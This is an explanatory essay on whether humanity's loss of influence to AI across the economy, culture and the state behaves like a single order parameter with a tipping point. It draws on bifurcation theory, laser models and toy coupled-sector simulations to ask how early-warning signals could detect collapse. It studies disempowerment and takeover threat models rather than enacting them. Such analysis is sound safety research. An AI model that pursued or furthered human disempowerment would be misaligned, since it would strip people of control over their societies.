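# Whether human influence over society has a single order parameter

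## What an order parameter is, and what it would mean for human influence

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose their influence over society through many small steps of AI adoption, without a sudden takeover. Human influence here means the degree to which what people want and do shapes what the economy, culture and the state produce. Influence over all three might decline together, as if a single quantity drove them, and that quantity might reach a point where a small further change causes a collapse. Physicists use the term "order parameter" for a quantity like this, which governs the large-scale state of a system with many parts. Alternatively, the loss might consist of many separate changes, each at its own pace, with nothing connecting them. The difference matters in practice because ecologists and climate scientists have statistical methods for detecting an approaching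 collapse, and those methods work only if an order parameter exists and shows up in the data. Nobody appears to have tested directly which description fits human influence, so the evidence has to come from mathematics, social theory, models of AI adoption and data on societies.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, so one that fails people badly enough eventually breaks down. AI that outcompetes people at most tasks would weaken both. Firms, governments and individuals would each hand over work and decisions because the AI did them better or more cheaply, and those who held back would lose ground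 to those who did not. This could happen without any AI system plotting it. Humanity would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", possibly for good. The paper predicts that losses of human influence in one system would aggravate losses in the others.

The influence people could lose takes different forms in the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, they have influence as buyers and workers. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labour at around 60% for over a century. People sometimes use this influence deliberately, through strikes and boycotts, but most of it comes from ordinary buying and working. In culture, ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so ideas that ruined those people tended to die out with them. People also make, teach and criticise culture directly.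 In the state, citizens vote, pay taxes, and staff the offices and the army, where they can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so their governments have less need to listen to them.

Welfare is a poor guide to human influence. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a future in which people stay wealthy, or grow wealthier, while their share in economic and political decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs.

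*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) groups the thesis with other gradual scenarios that assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and criticizes the mechanisms behind them. Even people who take the risk seriously find the concept loosely defined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly just for military systems, which are a small part of what the concept covers.

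### A ball in a valley

The vocabulary of tipping points can be illustrated by a ball in a valley full of syrup, which makes it roll downhill slowly and never overshoot. The ball's position is the state variable, the quantity we want to track. The bottom of the valley is an equilibrium, where the ball stays until something disturbs it. Outside conditions set the shape of the valley, and a condition is a control parameter if its slow change alters how the system behaves. In the case of human influence, the ball's position might represent how much influence people have, and the control parameter might be AI capability.

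Now push the ball a little way up the slope and let go. Close to the bottom, its speed is proportional to its distance from the bottom, so the disturbance shrinks as e^(−kt), where t is time and k is the return rate. A sharply curved valley has a high k, a flat one a low k. The return time follows at once:

return time = 1/(return rate)

After one return time, about 37% of the original push remains. If the valley flattens, k falls and the ball takes longer to come back, which is called critical slowing down. *Slow Recovery from Perturbations* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) explains why this has to happen. At the threshold where an equilibrium loses its stability, it neither attracts nor repels the ball, so the return rate is zero. The rate is positive on the safe side of the threshold, so by continuity it must decline over some range before the threshold.

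Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, a review of tipping in the Earth system, use a standard equation that makes the picture exact:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ

Here x is the position of the ball and φ is the control parameter. The equation is a textbook example and not a model of society, but suppose for a moment that x measures human influence and that rising AI capability pushes φ down. The return rate at the valley bottom is 3x² − 1, and one can simply work out what happens (the units are arbitrary):

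| φ | Valley bottom (x) | Return rate | Return time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| −0.288 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| −0.357 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| −0.384 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| −0.385 | 0.58 | 0 | infinite |

In the last row, the valley bottom meets the top of the ridge beside it. A stable state and an unstable one merge and vanish, which is called a fold bifurcation. The ball then rolls to a second valley at about x = −1.15. Before the jump, x falls by less than half while the return time grows without limit, which is why it is useful to watch recovery as well as the level. Reversing φ slightly does not undo the jump, because the ball stays in the lower valley until φ has climbed to +0.385, where that valley also vanishes.

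In practice, researchers estimate how quickly a society recovers from its response to the small random disturbances that any system receives, rather than by pushing it and timing the recovery. If recovery is slow, the effects of these disturbances accumulate, so the variance of the measurements rises. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, so their autocorrelation rises too. Such statistics are called early-warning signals. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) treats the return time as more fundamental than autocorrelation, because autocorrelation also depends on how often measurements are taken.

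Slowing is an unreliable sign of collapse. Kefi (2013) found that it generally occurs when a system grows more sensitive to disturbance, whether or not a catastrophic shift is approaching. Some collapses also happen without slowing. Fang and colleagues describe noise-induced tipping, in which a large random shock throws the ball over a ridge that is still there, and rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change too fast for the ball to keep up with its valley.

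A ball on a line moves in one dimension, but a society has thousands of variables. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* gives the textbook case for systems with many variables, in which the return rate at a fold reaches zero along one particular direction, and only disturbances along that direction recover slowly. So the ball in the valley describes a society only if such a direction exists.

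### Three meanings of "order parameter"

The term comes from the theory of phase transitions that the physicist Lev Landau published in 1937. Heat a piece of iron past a critical temperature and its magnetization vanishes. Cool it again and magnetization returns, weakly at first. Magnetization is the order parameter here: zero in one phase, nonzero in the other. Hohenberg and Krekhov (2014), in *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns*, describe how physicists arrive at such a quantity by averaging over small regions until the atomic details drop out. For a simple magnet, Landau's theory assigns each magnetization m a free energy, which plays the part of the height of the landscape:

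F(m) = a(T − T_c)m² + (b/2)m⁴

T is the temperature, T_c its critical value, and a and b are positive constants. Above T_c there is a single valley at m = 0. Below T_c that valley becomes a bump between two new valleys at m = ±√(a(T_c − T)/b), so the magnetization grows continuously from zero. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* points out that critical slowing down in physics belongs to continuous transitions like this one, whereas the collapses that worry ecologists are of a different type. Landau's meaning also transfers badly to society. It would require a phase in which human influence is exactly zero, not just small, and it is hard to see what would make zero special there, as symmetry does for a magnet.

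Hermann Haken, who founded the field of synergetics (the study of how many parts produce order by acting together), extended the term to systems that a flow of energy keeps going, such as lasers. His version rests on the notion of a collective mode, a fixed pattern in which many variables move together. Let x_i be the departure of variable i from its usual value. If a single mode dominates, then

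x_i(t) ≈ v_i ξ(t)

where the numbers v_i describe the pattern and stay fixed, and only the amplitude ξ changes with time. Far from any threshold, a disturbance of this pattern dies away. At a critical value of the control parameter it stops dying away and starts to grow. Its amplitude ξ is then the order parameter, and near the threshold the faster variables follow it, which is Haken's slaving principle.

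Haken (2017), in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*, uses the example of a swimming pool. When there are only a few swimmers, they go wherever they like. Beyond a certain density, they get in each other's way so much that they start to swim in circles, and anyone who jumps in has to join. The circling describes the state of the whole pool and also determines what each swimmer does. Haken's criteria for an order parameter are that it concerns the whole system, changes slowly while the parts change fast, and is practically unaffected by a change in one part or a minority of parts. One can check the difference in speed by timing how the order parameter and the parts react to a disturbance. Haken reports that many sociologists strongly criticise the idea that an order parameter "slaves" the parts, because people are free in their decisions. He allows for different strengths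 of slaving, which seems right for society but also makes the claim harder to refute.

Hohenberg and Krekhov use similar equations for Landau's magnets and for patterns that arise far from equilibrium, but warn that the analogy is "formal, rather than physical". For the patterns, the equations hold only close to the instability. Still, Haken's sense of "order parameter" is the relevant one for tipping points in human influence. If human influence had an order parameter in this sense, labour's share of income, the share of culture that people make, and governments' dependence on their citizens would all move in roughly fixed proportions, and after a shock they would recover together or fail to recover together.

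A composite index differs from an order parameter and is much easier to construct. The European Commission's *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* defines it as an aggregate of individual indicators, with weights that commonly express their relative importance. People can choose the weights or derive them from the data by taking the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation among the indicators, but the result is still an index. The OECD, which publishes such indexes, notes that users often misinterpret them because they cannot see how the number was calculated.

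Anyone can compute an index of human influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but calls this conceptual shorthand that leaves open how influence is distributed among people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes an account by Bales in which AI disempowers people in three ways: AI systems exercise power over them, undermine their power to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A society could score badly on one of these and well on another, so an average would also depend on how they are weighted.

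### When an index is also an order parameter

An index of human influence is an order parameter only if its present value largely predicts its own future, without the details beneath it. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) gives the exact form of this test. Let X be the full state of the system and Z a summary computed from X. Then Z passes if

I(X_past ; Z_future | Z_past) = 0

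where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words: for someone who already knows the history of the summary, the history of all the details adds nothing to the forecast. No index of a real society will score exactly zero, so the useful question is how much the details add.

An index of human influence may not be enough to forecast its own future. Suppose human influence falls by 20% a year in the economy, 5% a year in culture and 1% a year in the state, and that the three do not affect each other. One society scores 0.9 in the economy, 0.6 in culture and 0.3 in the state, while another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both average 0.6 today, but after ten years the averages are about 0.24 and 0.40. Forecasting the index therefore requires the score for each sector. If instead the sectors affected each other so that their scores quickly converged to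 a common level, both societies would soon look alike, and one number would be enough.

The test matters for policy as well as forecasting. *Software in the natural world* (2024) proves that a summary that passes the test is also causally closed, meaning that every intervention that makes a difference to the summary can be made at the summary's own level, regardless of the underlying details. If a summary of human influence passed, it would hardly matter whether a government restored a given amount of influence through wages or through the courts. An exact pass therefore looks implausible, though an approximate one might not be.

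Passing the test is also not quite sufficient. Suppose cheap AI is a common driver that pushes down wages, human authorship and the discretion of officials, although none of the three affects the others. Their average will decline smoothly, and its own past will predict it rather well because smooth trends are easy to extrapolate. Haken's check on disturbances can help distinguish this case from a collective mode. If a strong union contract restores wages in one country and a collective mode governs the three variables, either the gain in wages will fade or the other two will rise with it. Under a common driver, wages will stay up relative to the trend and the other two won't respond.

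### Four positions

If a single collective mode governs human influence, a fold is conceivable for society as a whole, and it makes sense to look for slowing in measurements that pick up that mode. But a single mode does not imply a tipping point, because the valley could slide sideways without flattening. Influence would then decline smoothly everywhere together, and the return time would not change.

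Human influence might also have a few modes. Haken cites work with J. A. Scott Kelso in which two order parameters governed hearing, movement and the activity of the central nervous system. *Active Matter Synchronization and Synergetics* (Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of agents that produce goods and influence each other's output. When the agents cooperated, they formed several groups, each with its own synchronized cycles of output. The order parameter, a measure of how closely the cycles agree, was large within groups and small across them. If countries or blocs of sectors behaved like those groups, a global average would hide the order inside each of them.

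Another view is that each sector of society has its own stable state and its own threshold for leaving it. Earth scientists treat the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic overturning circulation as separate tipping elements with separate thresholds, although Fang and colleagues stress that the collapse of one can trigger the collapse of another. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this view when they propose separate metrics for the economy, culture and politics and list "tipping points in these systems" among the open research questions, but they do not commit to it.

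The remaining position is many-dimensional drift, in which many variables change at their own rates and no collective mode governs them. Kulveit and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they remark that the loss might come from the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts. But they also emphasize that the systems reinforce each other, which suggests fewer modes. The thesis is compatible with all four positions, so it cannot by itself show which is right.

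Drift, a smooth loss of influence, can be as complete and permanent as a sudden loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* names two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive, neither of which depends on speed: they have lost meaningful influence, and they have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways the means of recovery could wear away gradually, without a fold. Firms and individuals could stop investing in skills that AI will soon supply, laws could grow too complex for people to follow without AI, and automated police and armies could make revolt, a population's last resort, less and less feasible. A fold does not have to be permanent, since the ball in the equation above returns once φ has risen far enough. Drift also has its own disadvantage because people may fail to notice a series of subtle losses until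 they have already ceded their authority, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns.

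## When mathematics allows many variables to be replaced by one

Whether human influence has one order parameter, a few or none is mostly a question about society, but part of it is mathematical and has a definite answer. Close to certain thresholds, a system with any number of variables behaves as if it had only one. This is a theorem, so it applies to any society or physical system that meets its conditions, but it does not cover what happens far from the threshold. The result and its limits are easiest to see in a laser, where one can follow every step.

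### The laser

Schweitzer and colleagues recall that Haken often used the laser to explain his ideas. A laser consists of a material between two mirrors and a pump that feeds energy into the material's atoms. Atoms with this added energy are called "excited". Light that passes an excited atom triggers it to emit more light of the same kind, while some of the light leaks out through the mirrors. If the pump is weak, light leaks out faster than the atoms emit it, and any light between the mirrors dies away. If the pump is strong enough, the light builds up into a beam.

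Takemura, Takiguchi and Notomi (2019), in *Probing the Ginzburg-Landau potential for lasers using higher-order photon correlations*, describe this with two variables, the intensity of the light I and the number of excited atoms N (in a semiconductor laser, charge carriers take the place of the atoms):

dI/dt = −cI + βaNI

dN/dt = P − aN − βaNI

Light leaks out at rate c. Excited atoms lose energy at rate a even when there is no light. P is the strength of the pump, and β is a small number that measures how much of the atoms' spontaneous light goes into the beam. The product NI appears in both equations because the light gains what the atoms give up.

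**Linearize.** The dark laser, with I = 0 and N = P/a, is an equilibrium. Disturb it slightly, by ΔI and ΔN. Both are small, so their product is negligible, and dropping it leaves

dΔI/dt = cε ΔI

dΔN/dt = −a ΔN − βP ΔI

Here ε is the pump's relative distance from the threshold P = c/β, so ε = −0.1 means 10% below it.

**Finding the eigenvalues**

Some patterns of disturbance keep their shape as they grow or shrink. An eigenvalue is the growth rate of such a pattern, and it is negative when the pattern shrinks. The return rate of the ball in the valley is an eigenvalue with its sign reversed. The dark laser has two eigenvalues, cε and −a.

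As the pump approaches the threshold from below, cε goes to zero while −a stays fixed. If c = 1 and a = 100, then at 10% below the threshold the return rate is 0.1 for the light and 100 for the atoms. At 1% below, the light's rate drops to 0.01, so the atoms recover ten thousand times faster than the light.

**Let the fast variable follow.** Since the atoms adjust almost at once, one can set dN/dt to zero and solve for N:

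N = (P/a)/(1 + βI) ≈ (P/a)(1 − βI)

The stronger the light, the fewer atoms remain excited, because the light takes energy from them. The number of excited atoms now depends only on the current amount of light, not on its own earlier values, as Haken's slaving principle requires.

**Substitute.** Putting this N into the equation for the light gives, near the threshold,

dI/dt ≈ cεI − cβI²

One equation remains, and the light's present intensity is enough to predict the laser's behavior. The atoms still matter because together they produce the light that determines how many of them stay excited, a relationship Haken calls circular causality.

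Above the laser's threshold, the equation has a stable state at I = ε/β, which grows continuously from zero as the pump gets stronger. The threshold is therefore not a fold, where the state would jump. The laser is an example of how two variables can be reduced to one, and the same procedure works at a fold, but the example is no reason to expect a collapse.

Takemura and colleagues tested the approximation by simulating both equations with noise for three values of a/c and checking whether the light fluctuated as the single equation predicts. It did at a/c = 100, which is typical of gas lasers. It also did at a/c = 1, which surprised them because the atoms then have no built-in tendency to respond faster than the light. The threshold itself creates the difference in speed, because the light responds more slowly there and the atoms do not. At a/c = 0.01, in the range of ordinary semiconductor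 lasers, the single equation failed.

The eigenvalues explain the failure. With c = 1 and a = 0.01, the return rates at 10% below the threshold are 0.1 for the light and 0.01 for the atoms, so the atoms are the slow variable. The light becomes slower than the atoms only within 1% of the threshold. From about 0.25% above the threshold, light and atoms oscillate together, so neither follows the other. Takemura and colleagues found that even exactly at the threshold, the one-variable description held only for disturbances of up to about ten photons, which the laser's own noise easily exceeds. In the same simulations, a laser pumped 10% above the threshold would contain about a thousand photons. The reduction is always valid sufficiently close to the threshold, but that range may be too narrow to be useful.

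### The general theorem

The centre manifold theorem extends this to systems of any size. In the version given by the *Centre manifold* entry of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, one takes any number of smooth equations and an equilibrium at which some eigenvalues have zero real part. Call these eigenvalues critical. If there are m of them, a smooth m-dimensional surface passes through the equilibrium, and a system that starts on this surface stays on it as long as it remains nearby. On the surface, the other variables v are a function of the m critical ones u, so v = V(u). Close to the equilibrium, the whole system then behaves like

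du/dt = Bu + g(u, V(u))

dv/dt = Cv

where B and C are matrices of constants and g contains the curved part of the equations. If all the other eigenvalues are negative, v just dies away, and everything interesting happens in u. A related theorem by Shoshitaishvili shows that the number of variables stays the same when the control parameter is slightly off its critical value, which matters because nobody wants to wait until the threshold for the reduction to apply.

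If there is only one critical eigenvalue, u is a single number, however many variables the system has. In the laser, u is the light. In a society, u would be the amplitude of a collective mode in wages, authorship, official discretion and so on. The theorem doesn't require these variables to have anything in common or to share a unit of measurement.

### What the conditions mean for a society

Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points on complex networks*, states the conditions for many interacting elements on a network. A stable equilibrium persists as the control parameter changes, until one real eigenvalue reaches zero while all the others stay at least a fixed distance from zero. A real system must also stay near its equilibrium as the parameter changes.

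That last requirement is hard to meet during a technological upheaval. Suppose labour markets need ten years to absorb a shock, and advances in AI change what firms can automate every two years. An eigenvalue computed at the labour-market equilibrium would then describe the stability of a state that society never gets near. Some variables can still have an equilibrium while others keep changing. Output can grow for a century while labour's share of it hardly changes, and the share is then a reasonable candidate. But one would have to show for each variable that it returns to an equilibrium value after a disturbance. Near a fold, the system eventually stops tracking its equilibrium however slowly conditions change, because the return time grows without limit.

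The gap between slow and fast rates can also mislead, because the slowest pattern today may not be the one that will lose its stability. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* gives an example with two variables in which the return rate of a harmless pattern stays at about 2.8. The pattern that will eventually collapse recovers faster than that until shortly before the threshold, so anyone who measured the slowest recovery would see no trend for most of the approach to the threshold. A society probably has many harmless slow variables of this kind. Demographic change and the turnover of judges, for example, are always slow, for reasons unrelated to a threshold.

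One variable is also too few if the critical eigenvalues are a complex pair. The disturbance then spirals, so describing it takes two numbers, roughly the size of the swing and its point in the cycle. This loss of stability is called a Hopf bifurcation. Hopf bifurcations also occur in lasers. *The Lorenz model for single-mode homogeneously broadened laser* (2013) uses three equations for a laser with a leaky cavity and a strong pump, whose steady beam suddenly gives way to large pulses. *Instabilities of the continuous superradiant laser* (2026) attributes pulses in another type of laser to atoms emitting light so fast that they can reabsorb it before it leaks out. Neither the state of the atoms nor the light can then simply follow the other.

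Something similar could happen in society. Firms and governments might delegate more to AI until accidents led to strict rules, then delegate more again once memories faded and the rules lapsed. If each swing were larger than the last, the system would be losing its stability, and predicting its behavior would require knowing both the level of delegation and how strict the rules were.

Such swings require influences of opposite sign, as when delegation leads to rules that hold delegation back. A system is cooperative if all its influences are reinforcing, meaning that an increase in any variable either raises the others or leaves them unchanged. If influence can also travel from every variable to every other, perhaps through intermediaries, Masuda's framework implies that the slowest pattern has a single real eigenvalue and that all variables move in the same direction in it. The mutual aggravation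 that Kulveit and colleagues predict is cooperative in this sense. If they are right about all the links, and if there is a threshold, the economy, culture and the state would all take part in the critical pattern. Backlash against AI would be an influence of the opposite sign, and with enough of it this result would no longer be guaranteed.

### One critical direction at every ordinary fold

The theorem allows several eigenvalues to reach zero at once, which would require several variables, but this takes a coincidence. Crawford (1991), in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, calls a bifurcation generic if it still occurs after a slight change to the equations. With one control parameter, the generic way for an equilibrium to lose stability through a real eigenvalue is the fold, where a single eigenvalue reaches zero. Two would reach zero together only if someone tuned a further parameter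 or the system had a special symmetry. For example, three identical sectors with no links between them would reach their thresholds at the same moment, but if they differed slightly, one would reach its threshold first.

So any generic fold has one critical direction near it. This follows from the mathematics and doesn't depend on any study of society. If human influence is heading for an ordinary fold, then near the fold a single number governs how that influence is lost, however complicated society looks today. The disagreements are about whether such a fold exists, whether society is near an equilibrium at all, and whether the critical direction involves all of society or only part of it.

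The theorem assumes an instability and derives its consequences, so it can't show that a fold exists. Whether AI adoption produces a fold depends on the nonlinear terms in the equations, for example on whether dependence on AI reinforces itself strongly enough. That information has to come from a model or from data.

Masuda notes that the return rate falls with the square root of the distance to the threshold at a fold, but in direct proportion to that distance in the laser. When the control parameter has covered 99% of the way to the threshold, the return rate is therefore still about a tenth of its original value at a fold, compared with a hundredth in the laser. A society approaching a fold may thus have one dominant mode only in the last stretch, and many-dimensional drift could be a fair description of everything before that.

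### An example with three sectors

A small model shows how a collective mode emerges from coupling. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the departures of human influence in the economy, culture and the state from their usual levels. Each returns at rate 1 on its own, and each pair affects each other with strength k:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + k(x₂ + x₃) + noise

and likewise for x₂ and x₃. The noise has equal strength in all three sectors and is independent between them. The model is an illustration and nobody has fitted it to data.

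Adding the three equations shows that the sum of the departures returns at rate 1 − 2k. Subtracting one equation from another shows that the difference between two sectors returns at rate 1 + k. The model therefore has one collective mode, in which all three sectors move together, and two modes made up of differences between sectors. Coupling slows the recovery of the collective mode because a loss in one sector lowers the others, which then lower it further. Differences shrink faster with coupling because the sectors pull each other closer together.

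A mode with return rate λ that receives noise of strength σ has variance σ²/(2λ). The collective mode's share of the total is therefore

share = [1/(1 − 2k)] / [1/(1 − 2k) + 2/(1 + k)]

Lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next, is e^(−λ) if the measurements are one time unit apart. For different strengths of coupling this gives:

| k | Return rate, collective mode | Return rate, other two modes | Collective mode's share of variance | Lag-one autocorrelation, collective mode |
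| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 41% | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 62% | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 88% | 0.90 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.49 | 97% | 0.98 |

At k = 0.1 there is hardly any collective mode. It holds 41% of the variance, compared with a third at k = 0. At k = 0.45 one number describes the society fairly well, and a sector that departs from the others rejoins them long before all three recover. At k = 0.5 the collective mode stops recovering. Because the equations are linear, they can't be used to determine whether what follows is a fold or something milder.

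Masuda's framework includes a general version of the last rows. Near the threshold, the matrix of variances and covariances C is approximately

C ≈ (s²/(2λ₁)) v vᵀ

where λ₁ is the vanishing return rate, v is the critical pattern and s² measures how strongly the noise excites it. As λ₁ goes to zero, this single term outgrows all the others, so almost all fluctuation ends up in one pattern.

One variable can also dominate when coupling is weak. If k stays at 0.1 but AI lowers each sector's own recovery rate from 1 to 0.21, the collective mode recovers at a rate of 0.01 and the others at 0.31. The collective mode then accounts for 94% of the variance. Sectors that barely affect each other can therefore collapse together if they are all about equally fragile.

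They probably won't be. Suppose that k = 0.1 and only the state's own recovery rate falls, while the economy and culture still recover at rate 1. The threshold comes when the state's rate reaches about 0.02. In the critical pattern, the economy and culture then each move by only 0.11 for every unit that the state moves, and about 98% of the pattern's variance is in the state. Masuda calls a pattern like this localized. For practical purposes it is a crisis of the state, even though all three sectors take part. The theorem guarantees that they all will when the coupling is cooperative, but it doesn't rule out some taking part by only a tiny amount.

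Comparing the model's sectors at one point in time is an unreliable way to spot trouble. As k rises from 0 to 0.45, the expected variance between the three sectors falls from 0.50σ² to 0.34σ². The collective mode moves all three equally, so its growing fluctuations don't add to the differences between them. In less symmetric systems the variance between elements can rise, but Masuda proves that part of this variance comes from differences in the elements' usual levels. A rise may therefore only mean that those levels are moving apart, without any element slowing down.

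### Slowing in one sector only

Suppose now that influence runs in one direction. The economy affects the state, for instance because governments depend on taxes from wages, but the state does not affect the economy. The economy returns at rate 1 and the state at rate r:

dx/dt = −x + noise

dy/dt = −ry + 0.5x + noise

The return rates of the whole system are 1 and r, whatever the strength of the link. When r falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance of the state rises elevenfold and it recovers much more slowly. The economy's variance, its lag-one autocorrelation of 0.37, and its speed of recovery after a shock all stay the same. A researcher who monitored the economy, perhaps because economic data are the best, would find no sign of a threshold.

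The economy still contributes to the trouble, because its ordinary ups and downs keep disturbing a state that can no longer recover from them. In Masuda's terms, a variable can help excite the critical pattern without taking part in it. The guarantee for cooperative systems does not cover this one-way coupling, because the state does not affect the economy in return.

Correlations are also misleading here. In the three-sector model, the sectors move more closely together as the threshold approaches, but in the one-way model the correlation between the economy and the state falls from 0.24 to 0.13, because the state's growing fluctuations mostly originate within the state itself. If influence instead runs from the sector near its threshold to the other sector, the slowing does spread, and the downstream sector fluctuates slowly even if its own recovery is healthy. Where to look therefore depends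 on the direction of influence, which makes Kulveit and colleagues' claim that it runs both ways very important.

### A common driver without any coupling

In a version of the model without coupling, cheap AI lowers the usual level of human influence in each sector by 20 over 100 time units. Each sector still returns to its own moving level at rate 1, so recovery never slows, and random disturbances scatter it around that level with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Human influence in any two sectors then correlates at 0.985, and the first principal component captures 99% of the variation, even though no sector affects any other. The same problem affects studies that extract such a component from historical data on societies.

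Removing the trend first helps. In the raw data, lag-one autocorrelation is about 0.99, as if the system were near a tipping point. After detrending, it is 0.37, the value implied by a return rate of 1.

But removing the trend does not remove common shocks. Recessions, wars and pandemics hit all sectors at once, so the fluctuations around the trend may be correlated even without coupling. If k = 0 in the three-sector model and the noise in each pair of sectors correlates at 0.82, the shared pattern holds 88% of the variance, as it did with independent noise and k = 0.45. Its autocorrelation, however, is 0.37 with the correlated noise and 0.90 with the coupling. The pattern's share of the variance is therefore poor evidence of a collective mode. Its recovery speed is better evidence, although a shock that fades slowly, such as a long recession, can also make recovery look slow.

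### Telling the cases apart

Haken's check on disturbances gives the clearest answer if one disturbs a single sector and watches all of them. Suppose that a court forces officials to decide certain cases themselves, which raises human influence in the state by one unit above its trend, or that a union contract does the same for the economy. The models above then predict the following departures after two time units:

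| Case | Raise the economy: left in the economy | Raise the economy: passed to the state | Raise the state: left in the state | Raise the state: passed to the economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual coupling, k = 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| One-way coupling, r = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Common driver, no coupling | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

Recovery after a shock shows whether any part of the system changes slowly. Under a common driver, a gain in any sector is mostly gone after two time units. In the one-way case, a gain in the economy fades just as quickly, but a gain in the state persists. Under mutual coupling, about two thirds of the gain disappears quickly from the sector that received it, and the rest lingers. Measuring only the initial drop would greatly overstate how fast the system recovers, so measurement has to continue after it.

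Spillover between sectors shows which sectors share the slow pattern. Under mutual coupling, all three soon settle at nearly the same level and decline together, so it hardly matters which one received the shock. In the one-way case, a gain in the economy spreads to the state, but a gain in the state does not spread to the other sectors. Spillover alone is not evidence of a threshold, since weakly coupled sectors far from any threshold also affect each other. The case for a collective mode that spans society requires both slow recovery and spillover.

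Clean shocks of this kind are rare. A court ruling may result from an earlier shift in public opinion, which may also affect the economy directly. The shock also has to be small enough for the system to stay near its equilibrium and large enough to stand out from the noise.

The remaining test is whether details about the sectors improve forecasts of the aggregate. It requires long records but no shock. Shalizi and Moore set a stricter standard in *What Is a Macrostate?*, under which a description is also incomplete if the aggregate's own history improves the forecast. Their example is a magnet whose response to a magnetic field depends on which fields it has been exposed to before. Adding its current magnetization to the description makes that history unnecessary. An index of human influence would be incomplete in the same way if a society's response to new AI systems depended on how it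 had reached its present score. The missing variable might be the skills that people have kept or lost.

Shalizi and Moore also point out that how much detail is enough depends on the question. Someone who wants to predict only global averages doesn't need local detail. A single index could therefore forecast average human influence well enough but be useless for forecasting who will lose it.

The models above show that passing the test is weak evidence for a collective mode. In the three-sector model, the average obeys its own equation for every value of k, including k = 0, so three unconnected sectors pass perfectly merely because they recover at the same rate. The one-way model nearly passes too. Because the slow state dominates the average, knowing both sectors instead of only their average improves the forecast one time unit ahead by less than one percentage point of variance. A clear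 failure is more informative, because it means that the index is not an order parameter, at least for the range of conditions in the data.

When a single variable fails to describe a system, the failure can be hard to detect. Suppose three uncoupled sectors have return rates of 0.2, 1 and 2. Their current average explains 49% of the variance in the average one time unit later, and knowing all three sectors raises this to 54%. With thirty yearly observations, that difference would usually be too small to detect. Sectors that recover at very different rates, or that diverge over decades, would be easier to distinguish from a single mode.

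## Arguments about how tightly the parts of society are coupled

In the three-sector model, a collective mode emerged as the coupling strength k increased. Nobody has measured k for a real society, so people can only argue about whether the economy, culture and the state affect each other strongly enough to produce such a mode, in which direction they affect each other, and whether countries are similar enough for human influence to collapse worldwide.

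### How losses might spread

One objection to the gradual disempowerment thesis is that the economy, culture and the state keep each other in check. States regulate markets, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three replies, two about coupling and one about a common driver.

Their first reply is that anyone with influence in one system can use it in another, whether or not this benefits people. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to sway both governments and attitudes to smoking. A firm that needs fewer workers because of AI could spend its profits on lobbying for laws that make it easier to replace people, which would increase its profits further. The economy and politics are therefore coupled in both directions. This coupling should also amplify gains in human influence, although Kulveit and colleagues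 concentrate on losses. Workers with bargaining power can support parties that protect unions, and stronger unions give workers more bargaining power.

Using one system to protect people from another can backfire. Suppose AI takes away most wages and the state replaces them with payments, funded by taxes on AI companies. People's incomes recover, but they lose influence over the state, because the government no longer needs their taxes and they now depend on it for their living. Kulveit and colleagues see the same problem in culture, where a state that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and watch.

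This is also coupling, but by itself it only moves a loss from one system to another. For a collective mode, people's loss of influence over the state would also have to weaken their position in the economy, for instance if a government that no longer needed its citizens cut payments to them. Kulveit and colleagues say that the state would gain economic leverage over people, but they don't estimate how much.

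The remaining reply is that similar incentives favour AI in all three systems. Firms adopt it to save money, states adopt it to keep up with rivals, and some people want AI partners and want others to stop disapproving of such relationships. These incentives would exist even if the three systems had no effect on each other, so they are a common driver. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect stronger incentives to use influence in one system to gain influence in the others. If so, the common driver would gradually increase the coupling, and evidence that the systems are only loosely connected today would be a poor guide to the future.

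Even real mutual reinforcement does not have to run away. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, describe this with the loop gain g, which is the further change that one unit of change causes after going once around a feedback loop. If g is below 1, the additions shrink with each round and the total comes to

total change = initial change/(1 − g)

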